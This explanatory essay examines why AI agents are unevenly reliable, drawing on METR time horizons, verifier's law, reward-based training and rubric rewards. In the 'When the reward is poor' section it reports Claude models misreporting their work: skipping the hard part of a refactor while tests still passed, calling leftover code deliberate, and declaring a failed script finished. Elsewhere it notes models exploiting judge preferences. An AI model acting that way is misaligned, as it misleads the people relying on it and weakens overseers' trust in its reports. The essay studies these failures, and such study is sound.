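Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do. They used one scaffold for each benchmark, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, and they plan to try others, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The choice of scaffold could matter a great deal, since changing it alone transformed scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The models they tested also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models.

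In their appendix, they answer the objection that measuring reliability separately is pointless because a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain. But no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder tests. Until then, two equally accurate models can still differ in the way A and B do. They also answer the objection that consistency is not always desirable, since someone brainstorming wants different ideas each time. They advise ignoring or reweighting any metric that doesn't suit the job.

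The first reply is right, but it addresses only the most extreme form of the objection. Reliability could rise with capability long before any agent reaches 100%, and on the tracker it does. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, partly because predictability scores tend to rise with accuracy. The gains are small, with ten extra points of accuracy corresponding to about 0.03 of reliability. Reliability has therefore improved, though "only small improvements" is a fair description.

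Earlier research was more pessimistic, including a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. In the Princeton results, larger models are generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, and smaller ones often match or beat them only in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Vendrow and colleagues for the finding that popular tests track capability but don't measure reliability. METR and the Princeton team now run every task several times, but most tests of agents still produce one number from one run.

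### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's work offers the best case that reliability follows capability after a delay. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the model usually takes several times less.

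*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cut the length of task GPT-5 could handle by a factor of about 5.5. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes.

METR reports that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling as fast as the 50% horizon, that factor means it will take about two and a half doublings to reach the current 50% horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the rate from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, which would make the delay well over a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the more recent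 models only, which would make the delay about ten months.

Many jobs need a success rate much higher than 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, which would have to double eight times to match its 50% horizon. Even if the horizon doubled every four months, that would take nearly three years.

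These calculations are rough and depend heavily on how difficulty rises with task length. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small gain in reliability could therefore have greatly lengthened an 80% horizon while it was in the 2-to-30-minute range.

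The original tasks no longer measure the newest models reliably. Cotra put the 50% horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was based partly on much longer tasks. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, Newsroom America reports. A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the overall trend more than the time horizon of any one model. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.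 But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

### Do small errors add up?

A common argument is that agents can't be trusted with long tasks because a small chance of error at each step compounds. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 70 steps right in a row is 0.99^70, or about 50%. For 300 steps, it is about 5%.

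The calculations are correct, but they assume that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Programmers make many mistakes and still finish their programs, because they notice when something doesn't run and fix it. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the chance of finishing 70 steps rises to 0.999^70, or 93%. Getting better at catching mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many.

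METR's figures for GPT-5 don't fit simple compounding either. If the agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than compounding predicts. It did better than predicted on long tasks. For tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compounding predicts 6% success, while the type of curve METR uses gives about 24%. The model repairing its own errors could explain some of this, but so could differences between tasks. If some nine-hour tasks are easy for a model and some half-hour tasks are impossible, the curve will flatten even if the model never repairs an error.

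Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Rabanser and colleagues describe Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 invented facts, stuck to them when users corrected it, and became stranger as conversations went on. Microsoft responded by limiting their length. An agent that writes a wrong assumption into its notes may build on it for hours. Whether errors accumulate or disappear depends largely on whether the agent detects them, so the poor discrimination scores are worrying. But those scores come from ratings given at the end of a task, so they don't directly measure how many mistakes an agent catches during the task.

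### Reliability in real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also compares agents with people who are new to a project, who are slower than those who know it well.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work with an estimate of what METR's test would show. For September 2026, the best models had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's test, but only about 12 minutes by OpenAI's internal figure and about 9 minutes by Google's. These gaps are 133-fold and 177-fold. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold.

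The estimate is weaker evidence than the companies' own figures. Naam derived it from an index of general capability, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR's earlier measurements became unreliable. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That requirement would shorten the horizon considerably but seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size by itself.

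The newest models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If Naam's comparison is roughly right, reliability in real work is improving as models become more capable, but falling further behind their results on tidy tests.

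## Why are models better at some tasks than others?

The leading explanation of the jagged frontier is that models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check their answers, because developers can then let them practise on an enormous scale. METR's tasks come with a program that can score the result, but most real work doesn't.

### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find that 83 divides it exactly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Every two digits added to the original number make this search about ten times longer, while the multiplication gets only slightly longer.

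Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as another example, since solving a puzzle takes many guesses but checking a finished grid takes moments. For other tasks, checking is as hard as doing, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

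Models show a similar pattern when they check answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that their checking accuracy, relative to their solving accuracy, was higher on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on tasks such as factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is easy to verify to the extent that it meets five conditions:

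1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that a better attempt earns a better score.

The factoring problem meets the first four but not the fifth, because no wrong pair of numbers is better than another. Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions and keeps improving the best ones, has worked on problems of this kind.

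Tasks are also often easy to check because people have worked on them in advance. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark once somebody has solved it and written an answer key. A good set of tests will quickly expose a faulty program, but the tests can take days to write.

The 900-digit sum is an exception. Checking it is no easier than doing it, but a computer can do either instantly, so a developer could generate unlimited practice sums with answers. Training requires an automatic, accurate check that takes little computation, but the check doesn't have to be easier than the task.

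Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI tests have been easy to check, and that models have so far solved them. But he also observes that hard-to-check tests tend not to become popular. If researchers rarely build such tests, a long record of solved tests can't show that models do worse on work that is hard to check.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computers. In the 1980s, what best predicted whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could write exact rules for it, as they could for bookkeeping. Now it is whether a model can practise the task. Karpathy says the practice environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the model can start again, make many attempts and have them scored automatically. A company can't rerun a product launch a thousand times, even if it measures the sales perfectly.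 For tasks like that, Karpathy writes, developers must rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over. He therefore expects models to lag at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

### How practice works

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a pretrained model and gave it 32 questions at each training step, and the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answer with the known one for maths questions, and ran the code against a set of tests for coding questions. The model also got a reward for using the right format, which the example below omits.

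Suppose that an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward, r, compared with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failing one gets −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less so. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

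DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps to produce a model called R1-Zero. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no worked solutions, but the model's answers grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to its narrow training on reasoning problems. For its next model, R1, the company also trained on general requests. No program can judge whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek used another model, trained on 66,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, to predict which answers were more helpful. It used such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training could teach R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring. This supports the leading explanation more directly than Wei's record of solved tests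 does, because it shows that a poor check limited how long a model could usefully train.

### Where practice stalls

The same formula explains why practice fails on tasks that are far too hard. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 pass. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures, when each answer passes with probability p:

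s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model gets a question right half the time, a group of 16 answers will almost certainly include both right and wrong ones. At a success rate of 1 in 100, about 15% of groups are mixed. At 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% are, so nearly all the computing power spent on the question is wasted.

In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) calls a reward stuck at zero the "cold-start problem". Verma advises training the model on worked examples first, then giving partial credit if the reward is still zero. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), giving partial credit to programs that merely built made training possible, but also encouraged the model to write templates designed to build.

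According to that study, models also learn from this kind of training mainly on tasks they sometimes solve and sometimes fail. In METR's results for GPT-5, those would be a third of the tasks. The training is therefore good at making a model reliable on tasks it already solves occasionally, but much worse at getting it to solve a task for the first time.

Long tasks are also difficult because feedback comes late in training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that in the simplest form of this training, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anything scores its solution, and that it learns nothing until then. He expects developers to make more use of "value functions", which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once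 that something went wrong.

### Easy to check and still wrong

The most famous failures are on tasks that are easy to check, so difficulty of checking can't explain them. A very short program could mark answers to how many r's are in "strawberry", whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, or whether to drive to the car wash. These tasks meet Wei's first four conditions as well as competition mathematics does. The failures are consistent with verifier's law, which is about how easily developers *could* train a model, but they show that something other than ease of checking determines what developers actually train it on.

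In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an on-stage interview, Karpathy expanded his earlier account, attributing jaggedness both to whether a task is "verifiable" and to whether "labs care" about it. Labs build many practice environments for code because code is valuable, and they leave out checkable tasks that few people would pay for. He was astonished that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program and still tell him to walk to the car wash.

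Pretraining data matters too. Karpathy believes GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a huge number of chess games to the training data, though many people took the improvement for general progress. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club standard. It doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from those games, since GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. But if Karpathy is right, the model got much better at chess by training on records of games, without any checker rewarding its moves.

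Sutskever suspects that laboratories also choose practice tasks with public tests in mind, although his evidence is what he hears from people in the industry. Researchers want a new model to look good on release day, so they ask what training would help with the tests. He thinks they tailor the training to the tests inadvertently. This would help explain why models do so much better on METR's tidy tasks than on OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

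Two theoretical papers model how this unevenness could arise. Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to gaps in a model's knowledge, so areas of competence are separated by areas where errors are common. Shu's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited total amount of change to the model's parameters. If most of that change goes to a few skills, the gains will be uneven. Both explanations are plausible, but a mathematical model only establishes that a cause could produce jaggedness, and real language models may be jagged for other reasons.

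There is also good evidence that models improve at work that programs can't grade. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge output from 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from real jobs. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates were fairly even across types of work, ranging from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the written side of installation and repair.

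Models improve even where answers are hard to check, but they seem to improve faster where checking is easy. R1-Zero's failure rate on the AIME fell from 84% to 22% in a single training run, while the failure rate in the workers' survey fell from about 40% to 30% over more than a year. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the AIME is a narrow competition and the survey covers much of the economy.

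### Why practice doesn't carry over

Sutskever's explanation is that a model's practice at one task carries over only weakly to others, so it matters which tasks laboratories choose. Researchers call this carry-over generalisation, and he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who also does well after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, but even more so.

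Sutskever also described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Evolution may have prepared people to see well, but it can't have prepared them to program, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning than models do. He thinks machines could learn that way too, but he declined to explain how.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues in The Yale Review that a system relying on shortcuts will do well only as long as those shortcuts work. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. This suggests that its training data included the earlier problems or very similar ones. Mitchell also cites an image-recognition network that seemed good at identifying skin cancer but was relying partly on the presence of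 rulers, which doctors often place beside malignant lesions.

Mitchell thinks models fail on unfamiliar problems because of how they learn. People explore the world with their bodies, out of curiosity and because they care about the results, whereas a language model learns to predict text. Her evidence for these failures is much stronger than her evidence for their cause. A system without a body might generalise well if someone found a better training method, as Sutskever expects.

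Models must generalise better than the worst examples suggest. Epoch AI found that scores on very different tests tend to rise together, and Sutskever said that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. Pretraining probably raises most skills together, and later practice raises some of them much further.

### Context, adversaries and physical work

Toner lists three more sources of unevenness, which could persist even if models generalised well.

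The first reason is that some tasks depend on context that nobody can paste into a prompt. A codebase is ideal for a model because it is all text. Toner contrasts it with the work of a colleague who manages research money at Georgetown University. Her colleague has to use several awkward web portals, follow guidance that is sometimes out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call. A brilliant newcomer would also struggle on the first day, so a model's apparent lack of ability at such work is partly a lack of information.

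Another reason is that some tasks involve adversaries. A scientist using a model to analyse data wants it to succeed, but a hacker writing to a company's customer service agent wants it to fail. An average success rate can be very misleading when someone is looking for failures. If an agent mishandles only one message in a thousand, honest customers will rarely notice, but an attacker who finds that message can send it repeatedly.

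Physical work is the most obvious gap, and Toner argues that it also affects jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most of the work online but still benefits from walking around the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't quite work and builds new ones. She doubts that a model without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior scientist with decades in the laboratory. These are well-chosen examples rather than measurements, and she expects AI to keep improving in all three areas.

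### A network that learned only what it needed

None of these accounts explains well why a model can master an advanced task but not the simpler skills it seems to depend on. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied this in a neural network small enough to examine closely.

The network's input is a series of boards, each with four weights spread across five slots. A slot can hold more than one weight. The simple skill is adding up the weight in each slot. The advanced task is predicting the category of the next board, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on what happened on earlier boards. Tsiokos trained the network only to make the predictions, then tested whether a simple classifier, called a linear probe, could recover each slot's total from the numbers inside the network.

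| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Total in slot 1, which the prediction needs | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Totals in the other four slots | 24–37% | 5–10% |

The network had learned to add up the slot it needed, while the other totals became harder to read than before training. When Tsiokos instead used a task that could depend on any slot, the probe recovered all five totals 88–95% of the time.

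The networks made mistakes even on the useful skill. The prediction depends on whether slot 1 is light, medium or heavy, and in a later set of three runs, 433 of the 473 boards that the networks got wrong were close to a boundary between these categories. The average error in the earlier runs was tiny, so an overall score would have hidden such mistakes.

Training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that correctly added up all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot and trained it further on the predictions alone. After one update, three runs got only 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. Updates with a learning rate ten times smaller left at least 1,468 correct in every run.

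A toy model is useful because Tsiokos knew the right answer to every question and could change one thing at a time. Some comparisons used identical training data and still produced different numbers of errors, so gaps in the data can't be the only cause of jagged skill. But the network had about 40,000 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It handled no language and did not learn by trial and reward, and Tsiokos ran each version only three times. A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information was gone, since a more flexible probe still recovered the unneeded totals about 38% of the time. The experiment shows one way a system could be good at an advanced task and bad at a simple one, but someone would have to look for the same pattern inside a large language model to learn whether it explains any real failures.

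### How to tell the explanations apart

Progress in programming can't settle the matter, because code is easy to check, valuable to laboratories and plentiful in training data. The explanations differ more in what they predict about other tasks:

| If the main cause is... | ...then we should find that | A test |
|---|---|---|
| How easy answers are to check | Easily checked tasks improve more for the same effort | Train on two similar tasks with equal data and computing power, but give only one an accurate check |
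| What laboratories train on | Neglected tasks stay weak even when they are easy to check, then improve quickly once someone trains on them | Invent a checkable task, watch several generations of models, then add practice |
| Weak generalisation | Gains shrink quickly as tasks become less like the practised one | Train on one task and measure its neighbours |
| Missing context | Models catch up when they get the same information as an expert | Give an outside expert only what the model sees, and compare |
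| Adversaries | The same model does well with honest users and badly under attack | Pay people to make it fail |

The car-wash question supports the second explanation over the first, because its answer was always easy to check. The workers' survey is evidence against the strongest versions of the first and third explanations, because models improved broadly at work that no program could score. Experiments on whether practice transfers to hard-to-check work test the third explanation most directly.

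*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to rate 17,951 work tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. The criteria included whether a computer could check the result and simulate the setting. The 43.9% of tasks that require a body scored zero. Data entry scored highest, at 76 out of 100. Power plant operators and railway conductors scored much higher than they had on earlier measures of exposure to AI, while musicians and chief executives scored lower.

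If ease of checking matters most, AI should improve quickly at the screen-based parts of running a power plant once developers start to train on them, and slowly at a chief executive's work however much developers spend on it. If developers' priorities matter most, progress on both should depend on how much they spend. The ratings are only a language model's estimates of how feasible training is, so they can't show which factor matters most.

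Shu proposes a more direct test. If uneven training effort is the cause, the skills that receive most of the changes early in training should tend to be the ones that stand out at the end, and adding a reward for a neglected skill should revive it. Outsiders can try this on small open models, but only the companies that train the leading models have the records needed to test those.

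## Will failures persist where answers are hard to check?

No program can tell whether a literature course is dull, and Fable 5.2 didn't notice that the one it made for Mollick was. There is a common argument that models will go on failing at this sort of work:

1. Models become very good at a kind of work mainly by practising it for a reward.
2. Where answers are hard to check, the reward is poor, so some bad work earns it and some good work doesn't.
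3. Skill that models gain on easily checked work carries over only partly.
4. Models will therefore keep failing at hard-to-check work.

Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* makes a similar case, contrasting rapid gains in maths and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where checks are weak or come late.

Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that models will improve more slowly at hard-to-check work than at mathematics, and slow improvement can still make a model good enough to use. The first premise also leaves out pretraining. Practice may explain the largest recent gains, but pretraining seems to raise most skills together and may explain GPT-4's improvement at chess.

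### When the reward is poor

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that on hard-to-check tasks, leading models tended to oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. Its author had often given Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult projects to complete by themselves.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its operations could be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the leftover old code as a deliberate choice, for compatibility. When the author asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't. Another time, a script for setting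 up new computers failed with error messages, and the model reported only that the job was done.

These problems were worst on tasks that were large, that differed from ordinary programming, or that were hard for a program to check. The models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks. It seemed to the author that models were learning to make their work look good faster than they were learning to make it good.

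The author suspects that poor rewards caused this. If a grader can't easily see that the hardest part of a project is missing, a model may lose marks for attempting that part and visibly failing, but not for quietly skipping it. Over many projects, training would favour skipping the hard part and not mentioning it.

That explanation is plausible, but the post can't establish it. The author had no access to Anthropic's training records, used the models in unusually demanding ways, and often couldn't tell whether a model had a bad habit or lacked skill.

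A small experiment gives more direct evidence. Many models write out their "thinking" before they give a final answer. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on questions from experts in many fields. Another model scored each answer, and that score was the reward. The researchers then mixed the two halves, giving the old model's thinking to the trained model to finish, and the reverse:

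| Who did the thinking | Who wrote the answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 0.184 |
| Trained model | Old model | 0.185 |
| Old model | Trained model | 0.215 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 0.218 |

Nearly all of the gain came from how the trained model wrote its answers, and its thinking was hardly more useful than before. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can score better on general questions by improving the final answer alone, whereas a maths answer depends on sound reasoning. When they trained the same model on maths, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 64.2%. The new thinking alone raised it to 62.6%, but the new answering alone raised it to 62.5%, so the contrast is less clear than their explanation implies.

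They also found a partial remedy. In the first stage of training, they adjusted the model only for the words in its thinking, so it couldn't exploit the poor reward in the easiest way, by polishing its answer. Both its thinking and its answers then improved.

Redwood's author gave about a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as difficult for future models as the author's tasks were for Opus 4.6. But the author thought similar behaviour very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs are no help, and checking may be little easier than doing the work.

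The forecasts come due in April 2027. Two later results suggest difficulties remain. Fable 5.2 caught none of the flaws in Mollick's course unprompted, and neither it nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. But the forecasts are about how often models misreport their work, which neither test measured.

### How good does a reward have to be?

A model may still learn from a poor reward. DeepSeek's training loop compares each answer's score with the group's average, so the grader only has to score better answers higher than worse ones. If it scores every answer too high by the same amount, the average rises by that amount too, and the training is unaffected.

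A grader's random mistakes do limited harm because they push the model in different directions on different questions. Consistent mistakes are much worse. A grader that prefers long, confident answers, for example, will push the model towards length and confidence on every question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of random mistakes by giving some training questions wrong answers. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, still learned from the maths questions. Llama models had seen less mathematics, and they learned less from these questions once half or more of the answers were wrong. Qwen also learned less at that level of error on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training rewards stayed about as high even when most of the answers were wrong, which suggests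 that it was memorising them.

A model that already knows a subject can therefore still learn from a worse reward. This matters for the persistence argument because the leading models know a good deal about most professions. But random errors in the answer key are an easier test than a grader with a consistent weakness, which is the problem Redwood's author suspects.

### Rewards without an exact check

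Developers have several ways to reward work that a simple program can't grade. The most straightforward is to have a model compare each answer with a reference answer, so that a correct answer counts however it is worded. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a grader with 7 billion parameters to train another model of that size. The trained model beat a general-purpose Qwen model ten times larger by 8.6%.

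Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, used no separate grader. After the model has reasoned about a question, their software replaces its answer with the reference answer and records the probability the model gives to each word of that reference answer. The reward is the average of those probabilities, minus the average when the model does no reasoning. Training this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four general tests from 40.5% to 48.5%, compared with 44.4% for training with a rule-based checker.

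Both methods need someone to know the right answer already. Rubrics go further, because they can describe a good answer when there isn't a single right one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions in four steps:

1. A stronger model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
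2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o mini, marks each answer against the rubric.
4. Training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, as in DeepSeek's loop.

One way to do the marking is to decide each criterion separately and add up the results:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

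Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The answer should say that the baby needs urgent medical care (essential), avoid recommending aspirin (pitfall), explain how to take a temperature (important) and use plain language (optional). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that recommends urgent care and avoids aspirin, but meets neither of the other criteria, also scores 0.66. The second answer is safer, but training would treat the two as equally good.

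Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle in practice. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. In one comparison, they trained on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten with no guidance | 23.9% |
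| Mark out of ten after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and both together added 12. A model given good answers wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors', which makes the method much cheaper to extend.

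These gains may overstate how much the medical advice improved. HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, so the model was trained on the same style of marking. In the study's main medical comparison, GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a fairer check. The best rubric method still beat unguided marks there, by up to 7% in relative terms, but this was much less than the 31% on HealthBench.

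A fixed rubric can also stop helping as training continues. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short stories and found that this happened within a few hundred steps. The reward kept rising almost to its maximum, but the stories didn't get consistently better, because the model was exploiting the judge's preferences.

Their solution was to keep changing what the model is rewarded for. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories two at a time, and a story's reward on each criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. For example, a story that beats five of seven others gets 5/7. This method relies on the model often being able to recognise the better of two stories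 even when it rarely writes one that good.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction test, it beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained with a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. On another writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, and the original model scored 77.0. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so its stories could improve a lot and still not be good by professional standards.

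Developers can combine these methods with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites a study in which a mixture of exact and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that hard-to-check work offers no usable reward. But to write a rubric, someone must be able to say what good work contains. Doctors can do this for an answer about a baby with a fever, but it is much harder to do for a research plan, because the plan's best feature may be an idea that nobody thought to list.

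### Bad attempts can make a task look uncheckable

Sometimes the problem is that no model has yet produced an attempt worth marking. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In it, two programs, one of which is lying, argue over which handwritten digit an image shows and take turns revealing pixels to a judge. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

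GPT-3's code was close to nonsense. GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders. Later models got most of the program right but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, and all three of GPT-5.6's attempts substantially succeeded.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but someone who looked only at whether the experiment worked would have seen years of failure and then a sudden success. The researcher also argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with rewards, because the attempts were so bad that a checker could hardly have told them apart. Once models could write partial versions, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

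This is a good reason not to call a task uncheckable just because today's models do it badly. But in this case the task was to write code, and the researcher could list the requirements because the original experiment already existed. If experts can't agree on what a good research idea looks like, better attempts won't necessarily help them agree. Researchers could test this by showing experts ideas from several generations of models, without saying which model wrote which, and seeing whether they agree more often about the newer ones.

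### How far practice carries over

Where no grader is good enough, improvement has to come from pretraining or from practice on other tasks. Researchers have studied how well practice carries over, mostly by training models on maths and testing them on other subjects.

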